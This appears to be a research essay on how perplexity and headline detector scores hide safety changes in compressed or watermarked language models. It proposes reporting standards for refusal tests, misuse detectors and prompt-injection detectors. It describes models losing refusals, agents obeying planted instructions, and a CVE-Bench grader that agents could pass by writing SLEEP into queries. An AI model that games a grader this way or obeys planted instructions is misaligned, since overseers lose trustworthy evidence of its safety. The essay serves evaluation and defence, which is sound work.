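The GPT-4 figure of 10% is much more informative than 98.2%, but its reliability depends on the curve used to calculate it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling laws that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the law found by the standard procedure. They then extended the laws to 300 times the largest run's compute. The laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. These factors compare the highest and lowest estimates for each set, and some of the difference comes from the standard procedure not finding the best fit. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two laws that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

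I don't think this invalidates the method, because damage makes a model worse. To express the damage as lost compute, a developer needs only the part of the curve below the model's own compute, which smaller models can be used to measure, and not a Kaplan-style extrapolation to bigger models. OpenAI had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so its 10% figure could rest on interpolation. An outsider who uses a published scaling law, or applies one near its loss floor, doesn't have this safeguard. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at very large scale the floor dominates the loss entirely, so differences in training barely change it.

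The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a compute equivalent matches two models on average loss, so their abilities may still differ. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is presumably worse at many things, whereas a reconstruction might leave most predictions unchanged and ruin a few. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) improved the loss of several autoencoders with a short extra round of training, but the autoencoders' scores on other quality tests rose in some cases and fell in others.

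Quantization can change a model's predictions much more at some tokens than at others. In llama.cpp's tables, a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B has a perplexity 0.175 (0.028 nats) above the original, close to the gap of 0.2 in the invented report. The median change in the probability of the correct token was only 0.02 percentage points. But for one token in a thousand that probability fell by at least 56 points, and at 8% of positions the model's first choice of next token was different. A developer can't tell from the average whether any of those positions affect whether the model refuses or answers.

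## Changes in safety behaviour that average perplexity does not show

Researchers who compress the memory a language model uses while running usually judge the result by perplexity, accuracy and speed, as Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) point out in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Average perplexity can stay almost the same even when the model's behaviour has changed, so a developer who relies on it may wrongly conclude that the model is intact, including its refusals of harmful requests. A large change on a few tokens barely affects an average over thousands (dilution), and gains on some tokens can offset losses on others (cancellation).

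### Dilution

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and a change to the model raises the loss on one token in every thousand by 5 nats, which makes that token about 150 times less likely. The mean loss rises by 0.005 nats, and perplexity goes from 10.00 to 10.05. If the affected token is the first word of a refusal, a model that used to begin with "I can't" may now begin with "Sure" and go on to help.

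When the choice is close, a much smaller change is enough to flip it. Suppose the model always picks its most likely token, and gives "I" a probability of 52% and "Sure" 48%. Swapping the two probabilities raises the loss on "I" by 0.08 nats. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that would raise perplexity from 10 to 10.0008. If the test text comes from an encyclopedia, it probably contains no refusals, so the average doesn't include this position.

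Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can hide an error almost completely when a model copies a string of bits. Their result covers a broad class of models. If such a model confidently copies one sequence at every length, then at any sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with nearly the same perplexity. Suppose the string is 999 zeros followed by a one, and the model gives each zero a probability of 0.9999 but the final one only 0.01. The copy will be wrong, yet the perplexity of the correct string is 1.005.

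They also tried such strings on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. As the strings got longer, the perplexities of the all-zero string and the one with a different last bit came closer together, while the probability of copying that last bit fell sharply. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. The theorem shows only that such strings exist, not that they are common in ordinary text.

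### Cancellation

A simple example of cancellation uses a two-token vocabulary and a two-token text. The original model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the changed model gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.4 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 1/√0.4, or about 1.58, even though the prediction for each token has changed considerably.

Something similar happens in real models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared the log-probability of each token in a Wikipedia text before and after four kinds of quantization. The differences were roughly symmetric around zero.

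They found the same pattern in exam answers. One 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B-chat scored only 0.14 percentage points lower on MMLU than the original, but 6.49% of its answers had switched between right and wrong, with about 3.3% becoming wrong and about 3.2% becoming right. Models usually assign lower probability to their wrong answers than to their right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong ones more easily. Here 14.4% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 6.1% of the right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers happened to become right.

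### Does symmetric noise leave perplexity unchanged?

Dutta and colleagues also argue that perplexity stays the same however much symmetric noise is added to a model's log-probabilities. This is true if the changes in the log-probabilities of the correct tokens average zero, because perplexity depends only on the average log-probability of those tokens. But it isn't true of noise added before the probabilities are normalised to add up to 1.

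Suppose p_i is the original probability of token i, and ε_i is independent noise with a mean of zero. The new probability of the correct token y is p_y exp(ε_y)/Z, where Z = Σ p_i exp(ε_i) is the rescaling factor. Its log-probability is therefore

log q_y = log p_y + ε_y − log Z

The noise term averages to zero, but log Z has a positive average whenever the model gives more than one token some probability, so the log loss rises.

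The average of log Z also equals the average KL divergence between the old and new distributions. KL divergence measures how far a distribution Q has moved from a distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Dutta and colleagues report the KL divergence for Llama-2-13B-chat with added noise, so we can estimate what the perplexities should have been. The last column below lists these estimates, calculated as 5.70 times the exponential of the KL divergence.

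| Standard deviation of the noise | Tokens predicted correctly | KL divergence (nats) | Reported perplexity | Perplexity after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.00 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 58.2% | 0.20 | 5.70 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 1.86 | 5.70 | 37 |
| 5 | 21.5% | 5.67 | 5.70 | about 1,650 |

The constant 5.70 almost certainly comes from leaving out the rescaling. A model with that much noise would have such a high perplexity that the developer would notice.

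Small amounts of noise are harder to notice. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, average log loss rises by at most σ²/2. With σ = 0.2, that is 0.02 nats, which would raise perplexity from 10 to at most 10.2, as in the invented report. Yet the same noise would reverse the close choice between "I" and "Sure" about 39% of the time.

### Refusals after cache quantization

Xu and colleagues measured both perplexity and refusals after quantizing the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so developers like to store it with fewer bits. The researchers reduced the cache of 11 models from 16 bits per number to between 8 and 2, without changing the models' weights. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and used a classifier to label answers to harmful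 requests as refusals or compliance.

The table gives their results at 4 bits. "Refusals lost" is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | Perplexity, 16 bits → 4 bits | AdvBench refusal rate | Refusals lost, AdvBench | Refusals lost, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% | 20.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70 → 4.08 | 72.7% → 72.7% | 10.6% | 15.8% |
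| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.30 → 5.45 | 91.9% → 88.5% | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.54 → 6.60 | 96.9% → 93.5% | 4.8% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.86 → 7.50 | 93.8% → 91.9% | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.59 → 4.73 | 94.8% → 93.8% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.43 → 7.18 | 93.1% → 94.4% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.73 → 7.85 | 99.0% → 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.71 → 4.09 | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
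| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.02 → 10.25 | 98.1% → 98.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% | 85.5% |

Xu and colleagues use Mistral-7B as their main example of a model that loses its safety alignment without a large rise in perplexity. Its perplexity rose by only 3%, and 50 of its 328 refusals on AdvBench turned into compliance. But it also refused 44 requests that the original model had answered, so the net loss was six refusals, which is easily within chance. The model's decisions clearly changed, but these figures don't show that it became less safe overall.

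Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence of a hidden loss. Its perplexity also rose by 3%, and it lost 26 refusals on AdvBench while gaining at most eight. Even a refusal rate can hide changes if they cancel out. Mixtral refused 72.7% of the requests both before and after, although about 40 requests had switched from refusal to compliance and as many had switched the other way.

Some requests are so close to the boundary between refusal and compliance that almost any change switches the model's response. With an 8-bit cache, Mixtral's perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places, but the model lost 10% of its refusals on HarmBench.

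Xu and colleagues' tables don't support their further claim that, for most models, perplexity is still near its starting value at settings where alignment has already collapsed. At 4 bits, excluding Qwen-2.5-7B, whose perplexity rose enormously, only two models lost more than 10% of their refusals on AdvBench and five did on HarmBench. Two of those five, Mixtral and Yi-1.5-9B, refused slightly more HarmBench requests in total than before. At 2 bits, every model lost at least about half of its refusals, but perplexity also rose at least about tenfold, so anyone monitoring it would have noticed the damage.

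A repair experiment suggests why a model can lose refusals while its perplexity barely changes. Keeping the cache at 16 bits in only the first two of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers, with the rest at 4 bits, cut the share of lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. So the refusals depended heavily on a small part of the cache. Xu and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a few directions in the activations that carry little of the total signal. Noise could then exceed the signal in those directions while barely affecting ordinary predictions. Their derivation assumes that the signal in these directions is weak, so it explains a model's lost refusals only if this holds for that model.

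### Other measures of quality

Measures of answer quality can mislead in the same way. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models, including the originals and versions with quantized weights. It used three quality measures instead of perplexity: BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare an answer with a reference answer, and a coherence score. In nine versions, quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points or rose, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

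| Model and method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

A careful developer would suspect a change in the two Llama-3.2-1B cases, because compression shouldn't improve a model's answers by 8 points. Kadadekar's rule misses this because it counts any rise as preserved quality. The two Llama-3.2-3B versions are more worrying because quality hardly changed and the refusal rate still fell by more than 20 points.

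Kadadekar also found that every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. With only six models, mixed signs would usually appear even if quality and safety were unrelated, so they don't show that the relationship really reverses between models. But a developer who wants to skip safety tests needs a reliable positive relationship, and these results show no sign of one.

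### Watermarking

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that others can recognise the text as AI-written. The KGW method uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The split does not depend on what the tokens mean, so the first word of a refusal can end up on either list.

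*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested KGW and another method, Gumbel, on several models and found that safety behaviour changed in different directions. Phi-3-Mini became more cautious, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% and 9.1%) but gave more unsafe answers (up 1.2% and 3.9%).

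The Gumbel result is surprising because the method leaves the probability of every answer unchanged when averaged over all possible secret keys. One explanation may be that a developer uses a single key. The method chooses each token using random-looking scores computed from the key and the last few tokens. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same few tokens, so the first word of every answer could depend on the same scores, and some keys could push many answers towards refusal at once. Repeating the test with many keys would test this explanation.

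Verma and colleagues report that the shifts remain after they control for the rise in perplexity. Generating several watermarked answers and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity did little to reverse the shifts, which makes sense because a refusal and a harmful answer can be equally fluent. Keeping the answer that a separate model rated as best aligned worked much better, and two to four candidates were usually enough.

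### Edited and partly unlearned models

Developers sometimes edit single facts in a model or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning). They may then cite a small perplexity gap on general text as evidence that the model's other abilities were preserved.

A small rise in average perplexity is weak evidence that unlearning spared other knowledge, because the average dilutes large losses on rare tokens. Suppose that removing knowledge of a dangerous virus also damages ordinary virology, and that virology accounts for one token in 10,000 of the test text. Even if the model's loss on each of those tokens rises by 5 nats, perplexity rises only from 10 to 10.005. Average perplexity also can't show that the unlearning worked, since the dangerous material is even rarer in general text. The developer would need one test on the removed knowledge and another on closely related harmless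 knowledge.

Experiments on compressed models show that perplexity can miss this kind of selective loss. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked compressed models to define 429 rare English words. Two models compressed to about 2.6 bits per weight had similar rises in perplexity, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of the definitions it had got right before compression, while the second lost 43.6%. Before compression, one small model correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Afterwards, it answered that "dirge" wasn't an English word, but still used it in fluent sentences such as "We decided to take a dirge through Europe."

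Pruning, which removes weights from a model, can also damage some abilities much more than others. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), Ye, Hazra and colleagues compressed models in several ways and tested them on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked the methods by how much they harmed performance on classification, but not on questions that required calculation. Pruning cut accuracy on those questions by more than 40 percentage points.

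### Where perplexity gets the order right

Perplexity does better when a developer compares settings of one method on one model. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) reduced the activations of four models to 4 bits in several ways, with some 6-bit versions for comparison. They then asked the models factual questions to answer from memory. When they compared pairs of settings within each model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more correct answers in 33 of 34 pairs. The same was true of 27 of 29 pairs on questions about a short passage, and 21 of 23 on questions about long documents.

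This is good evidence that perplexity can help a developer choose between settings, although the 34 pairs share settings and so aren't independent tests. It doesn't show how much damage is acceptable. At the settings with the lowest perplexity, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on the factual questions fell by a relative 10% to 23%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that perplexity understates the damage, but this assumes that the two percentages should match, and there is no particular reason why they should. A 10% rise in perplexity is a 0.095-nat rise in cross-entropy, which would already look serious if converted to an equivalent reduction in training compute.

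Each model was also six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models knew as one that they all knew. Each lost between three and seventeen times as many correct answers as it gained, so the changes didn't cancel out as they did in Dutta and colleagues' exam answers. A test of rare facts would therefore have revealed this damage even without comparing individual answers.

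None of these tasks measured refusals, so the 33 correct comparisons don't show that perplexity also ranks settings by safety. In Xu and colleagues' results at 4 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its AdvBench refusals with a 12% rise in perplexity, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2% with a 3% rise. But these are different models, and within each model the largest perplexity rises did accompany the most obvious damage.

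### What to measure beside perplexity

KL divergence avoids cancellation because it can't be negative at any position. In the two-token example, where perplexity stayed at 1.58, the KL divergence is 0.19 nats at the first position and 0.22 at the second. Across Dutta and colleagues' compressed models, KL divergence and the share of changed MMLU answers had a rank correlation of 0.98.

Averaging KL divergence over a long text still dilutes rare changes, so a developer should also look at the largest values and at the positions where refusals begin. Those positions differ between models. When Xu and colleagues compared answers token by token, the compressed Qwen-2.5-7B always diverged from the original at the first token, while the compressed Mistral-7B diverged anywhere from the first token to the 31st. KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, since a model that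 has learned to refuse more harmful requests will differ from the original too.

Log loss can show much the same changes if the developer chooses the text well. When the original model samples the text from its own probabilities, the expected rise in log loss under the changed model equals the KL divergence. A developer could therefore have the original model respond to a set of harmful requests, then measure how much less probability the changed model assigns to each refusal.

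Counting changed answers is easier to explain to people outside the field. The developer gives both models the same items and reports separately how many answers got worse and how many got better. The difference shows whether the model got better or worse overall, and the sum shows how much it changed. Singh and colleagues describe a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. If the models sample their answers at random, the developer should also run the original model twice, because some answers will differ between runs by chance.

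The most direct evidence for a claim about safety is a test of the model's behaviour on both harmful and harmless requests. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.43 to 30.96. It refused 96.3% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 93.1%, but also 30.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6%. The AdvBench result alone would look like an improvement.

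## How to report a detector or a perplexity comparison

Many misleading detector scores and perplexity gaps would look less impressive if the developer published a few more numbers next to them.

### A minimum report for a detector

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| What counts as a positive, and where the positives and negatives came from | Crediting the detector with recognising a source |
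| The number of each, and all four counts (TP, FN, FP, TN) | Mistaking a high prevalence for a good detector |
| The number of unusable outputs, and how they count | Treating a failure to answer as a safe answer |
| The score of a constant detector | Admiring an F1 that "always flag" would match |
| The score of a blind baseline on the same items | Admiring a score that word counts or dates would match |
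| The score of a general model that someone simply asks the question | Building a special detector where a prompt would do |
| TPR at stated FPRs, with 95% intervals | Relying on an AUROC, or on "no false alarms" among 50 negatives |
| How the developer chose the threshold, and on which data | Tuning the detector to the test |
| Separate results for sources absent from training | Expecting the same performance on new traffic |
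| Precision at several plausible prevalences | Expecting most flags to be correct when positives are rare |

Picking the threshold after seeing the test labels inflates a detector's score. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a detector that scores items at random has a balanced accuracy of about 0.56 on average at its best threshold. With 500 of each, the figure is 0.52. The inflation grows if the developer also picks the best of several detectors on the same items. Setting the threshold on separate data is safer, for example at the score that 1% of harmless validation transcripts exceed. The FPR on the test set will then rarely be exactly 1%, so the developer should report the measured value.

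Confidence intervals matter because safety test sets are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval covers only the chance variation from sampling similar prompts. Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, token filter and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. A reader therefore needs the exact set-up as well as the interval.

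### Simple baseline strength

A single number can show how much of a method's result a simpler method would have achieved. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, call it simple baseline strength:

strength = (simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (method − trivial predictor)

The trivial predictor gives a constant answer or follows a fixed rule. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.92, a word-count classifier has 0.88 and chance is 0.50. The classifier's gain over chance is 0.38 and the probe's is 0.42, so the trivial predictor's strength is 0.38/0.42, or 0.90. A strength of 1 means that the trivial predictor matches the method. On WikiMIA, word counts beat the best membership inference attack, with a strength of 2.3 when performance is measured by TPR at an FPR of 5%.

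Ellington and colleagues applied the measure to 36 prediction tasks from papers in the *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* families of journals. Each paper had introduced a deep learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for each task. The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the baseline did at least as well as the published method.

None of those tasks involved building a safety detector, and some of the baselines were arguably not simple. The prompt asked only for a reasonable baseline that would run within 30 minutes without a graphics processor or pretrained weights, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. For most tasks, the model could also read the score it had to beat, though not the test answers. Still, the study shows that producing a respectable baseline can now take little effort, so researchers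 have less excuse for leaving one out.

The ratio depends on the metric. If the scores in the AUROC example follow normal distributions with equal spread, the TPR at an FPR of 1% is about 37% for the probe, 25% for the word-count classifier and 1% for the trivial predictor, so the ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.68. The ratio can also understate a large improvement near the top of the scale. A baseline with an AUROC of 0.98 has a ratio of 0.96 against a method with 0.998, yet it ranks ten times as many pairs wrongly as the method does. When the method barely beats chance, the denominator is so small that sampling error can produce almost any ratio. A developer should therefore report the scores of the method, the baseline and the trivial predictor beside the ratio.

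### Asking a general model

For a detector of harmful requests, an obvious baseline is to ask an ordinary language model whether the request is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, did this with BELLS, a benchmark for safeguards that screen users' requests. It contains 330 harmless requests, 330 borderline ones and 330 harmful ones, plus over 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. Six general models received a short instruction to print 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and competed with five specialised safeguards. The overall score is

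¼ × (plain harmful requests flagged) + ¼ × (jailbreaks flagged) + ½ × (1 − FPR)

where the FPR comes from plain harmless requests. The table gives three of the general models, all five safeguards and three invented detectors for comparison. (The paper's summary table seems to have the headings of its two detection rates swapped, because its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard missing nearly every plain request. The columns below correct this.)

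| System | Plain harmful requests flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
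| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |
| *Flags every jailbreak format, nothing else* | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.750 |
| *Always flags* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |
| *Never flags* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

All six general models scored higher than all five safeguards. But Mistral Large's lead over NeMo is far smaller than the margin of error, and NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it did the initial labelling. They also tested some products, such as Prompt Guard, on plain harmful requests that those products weren't built to catch. They argue that a real filter has to deal with every kind of misuse, which is reasonable from a buyer's perspective but a little unfair as a judgment of the product.

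The invented detector that flags every jailbreak format would beat three of the five safeguards without understanding any of the requests, because the score leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak formats. In a forum post about the work, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers say that specialised systems flag everything in a jailbreak template, even a question about hot chocolate. The detection rates in the table show that "everything" is an exaggeration, but leaving out harmless requests clearly inflates the scores of such systems.

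A good score as a detector can't replace a test of the model's behaviour, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels disagreed with its behaviour on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures include requests that the model called benign and then refused.

The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers and partly reversed the result. The specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%. The difference was not significant, but Qwen3Guard took about a quarter of the time. Two dedicated detectors beat the general models at spotting prompt injection (instructions planted to take over a model). PIGuard caught 92.1% with an FPR of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general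 models had instructions to look for harm, not injection, so a better prompt might narrow that gap.

General models kept their lead on jailbreaks, but detection rates alone don't show it. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but its false positive rate (FPR) was 81.9%, so its flags multiply the odds that a request is harmful by only 1.16 (the likelihood ratio). GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% with an FPR of 15.9%, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A ranking by detection rate alone would put a detector that flags every request at the top. Waibl and colleagues report both rates for every system, so readers can see the problem in their tables.

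Their work also provides two examples for other lines of the minimum report. Qwen3Guard's FPR of 0.0% is based on 300 harmless requests, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. They ran the test five times, but this doesn't lower that limit because the requests were the same each time. In an early run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system, but another Mistral model had written some of those requests. After a model from outside the test paraphrased them, the rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. The paraphrasing changed only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests, so the rate on those must have fallen by roughly 9 percentage points.

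### A minimum report for a perplexity comparison

Some of these lines apply to both kinds of perplexity gap, and some to only one.

| What to report | Applies to | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The text: its source, number of documents and number of tokens | Both | Generalising from encyclopedia articles to dangerous requests |
| The tokenizer, context limit and method of averaging | Both | Mistaking a difference in procedure for a difference in prediction |
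| Both perplexities, and the gap in nats per token | Both | Treating a rise of 0.2 from 3 like a rise of 0.2 from 30 |
| The spread across texts, and an AUROC if the developer wants to classify them | Two sets of texts | Mistaking a significant gap for a useful detector |
| Length, repetition and topic in each set | Two sets of texts | Crediting the wrong cause |
| The paired gap, with a standard error grouped by document | Two models | Dismissing a real change as noise, or the reverse |
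| A reference scale, such as the gap for a model that has plainly lost the behaviour | Two models | Calling a gap small without anything to compare it with |
| KL divergence, or the largest changes on single tokens | Two models | Missing changes that cancel out or affect few tokens |
| A direct test of the behaviour, with gains and losses counted separately | Two models | Using a fluency measure as a safety test |

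A developer with room for only one extra line should report the direct test, because a claim that the model is still safe is about its behaviour. The other lines show how far the perplexity gap can be trusted, which matters most to someone who is choosing between several ways of compressing the same model and wants to avoid testing each one in full.

### One announcement, read twice

Suppose a developer announces, "Our detector finds hijacked agents with an F1 of 0.92, and compressing the agent's model raised its perplexity by only 0.2." Most readers would conclude that the detector catches nearly every hijacking and that the compressed agent is as hard to hijack as before. The developer then fills in the missing lines with the results below, which are invented for this example.

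The detector from the earlier examples comfortably beat a constant answer, but the hijacked transcripts in its test came from testers and the harmless ones from customers. A word-count classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on the same transcripts, compared with the detector's 0.925, which gives a simple baseline strength of 0.89. The test therefore provides little reason to think the detector recognises hijackings rather than testers.

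So the developer keeps the threshold unchanged and collects new transcripts from a different group of testers, who produced both kinds while working on the same tasks in the same week.

| | Old transcripts | New transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 450/500 = 90% | 288/400 = 72% (67% to 76%) |
| FPR | 25/500 = 5% | 120/4,000 = 3.0% (2.5% to 3.6%) |
| Detector's balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.845 |
| Word counts' balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.55 |
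| Simple baseline strength | 0.89 | 0.14 |

Word counts now do little better than chance, so the detector is better than the first baseline suggested. But it misses 28% of hijackings, compared with 10% in the headline result. If one transcript in 1,000 is a hijacking, only about 2.3% of the detector's flags will be correct.

The perplexity claim is weaker. After compression, perplexity on encyclopedia articles rose from 10.0 to 10.2, or by 0.020 nats with a paired standard error of 0.003, so the change is real. For comparison, the developer trains a copy of the original model to obey planted instructions. Its perplexity on the same articles is 10.1. This copy has obviously lost the safe behaviour, yet its perplexity rose less than the compressed model's, so the small gap can't be evidence that the compressed model kept that behaviour.

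Finally, the developer gives both agents 1,000 tasks with planted instructions. The original agent follows the planted instructions on 60 tasks, and the compressed agent follows them on 130. On 90 tasks only the compressed agent follows them, and on 20 only the original does.

The two corrections multiply. If the original agent's 6% hijacking rate still held and the detector missed 10% of hijackings, 0.6% of attacks would succeed unnoticed. With a hijacking rate of 13% and a miss rate of 28%, the figure is 3.6%, or six times as many. (This assumes that the detector is equally good at spotting hijackings of the compressed agent, which the developer should check too.)

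### Checklists and official guidance

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published with their findings on do-nothing agents, already covers parts of this. It has sections on whether a task requires the ability in question, whether the grader recognises success, and how the developer reports results. The reporting criteria include statistical significance, guidelines for interpretation and suitable baselines. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every reporting criterion, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge.

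They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The automatic grader, which is also a detector, looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, whether or not the database executed it. The flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

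In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of items that pass or fail, typically without confidence intervals, and that only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. They advise calling this share an "observed frequency" rather than a probability. They also warn that perplexity measures how well a model fits particular text and doesn't directly estimate the risk of harm in use.

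Their most practical proposal is to weight each result by how common the request is in real use:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how much the result depends on prevalence. For violence and extremism, they list a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which should give 0.15%, but they print 1.15%. For sexual content, 84.8% and 5.93% should give 0.90%, but they print 0.12%. Both printed results would be correct if the two prevalences were swapped. Which category ranks higher depends on which prevalences are correct, and readers can notice the mistake only because the paper includes the inputs.

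Official guidance is more general. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, check that they have enough items to detect a difference, and compare automatic graders with human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends statistically robust baselines, such as human performance, so that readers can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

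That covers several lines of the minimum report, but the document excludes tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as the interpretation of results, so it leaves out most of the situations in which a developer would report a hijacking detector. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could reasonably treat a blind baseline as part of internal validity and a test on unseen sources as part of external validity.

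The network's document builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. In a separate publication, NIST applies a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

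### What laboratories publish

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's auto mode comes fairly close to the minimum report, because readers can use its figures to calculate confidence intervals and precision at any prevalence. The papers on Constitutional Classifiers++ and on Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are harder to use this way, because they report a flag rate and a single weighted error, respectively, and neither is enough to calculate precision.

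When a laboratory leaves a line out of its report, outsiders usually can't fill it in. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't include the safeguards that large AI companies run on their own models, because outsiders have no access to them. For those systems, the developer's report is often the only evidence available.

### Costs and limits

Measuring a low FPR takes thousands of negatives, but the developer doesn't have to read them all. The developer can run the detector on 100,000 ordinary transcripts and read only the ones it flags. At an FPR of 0.1%, those would be about 100 false alarms, plus any real hijackings. Beyer and colleagues similarly point out that harmless prompts take little compute to test, because each needs only one answer from the model, while a jailbreak may need hundreds of attempts.

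Misses are much harder to measure on real traffic. The original hijacking detector missed about one hijacking in every 9,500 unflagged transcripts, so finding ten misses would require reading roughly 95,000 of them. Developers will therefore continue to estimate the TPR from staged attacks, despite the problems caused by where those attacks come from.

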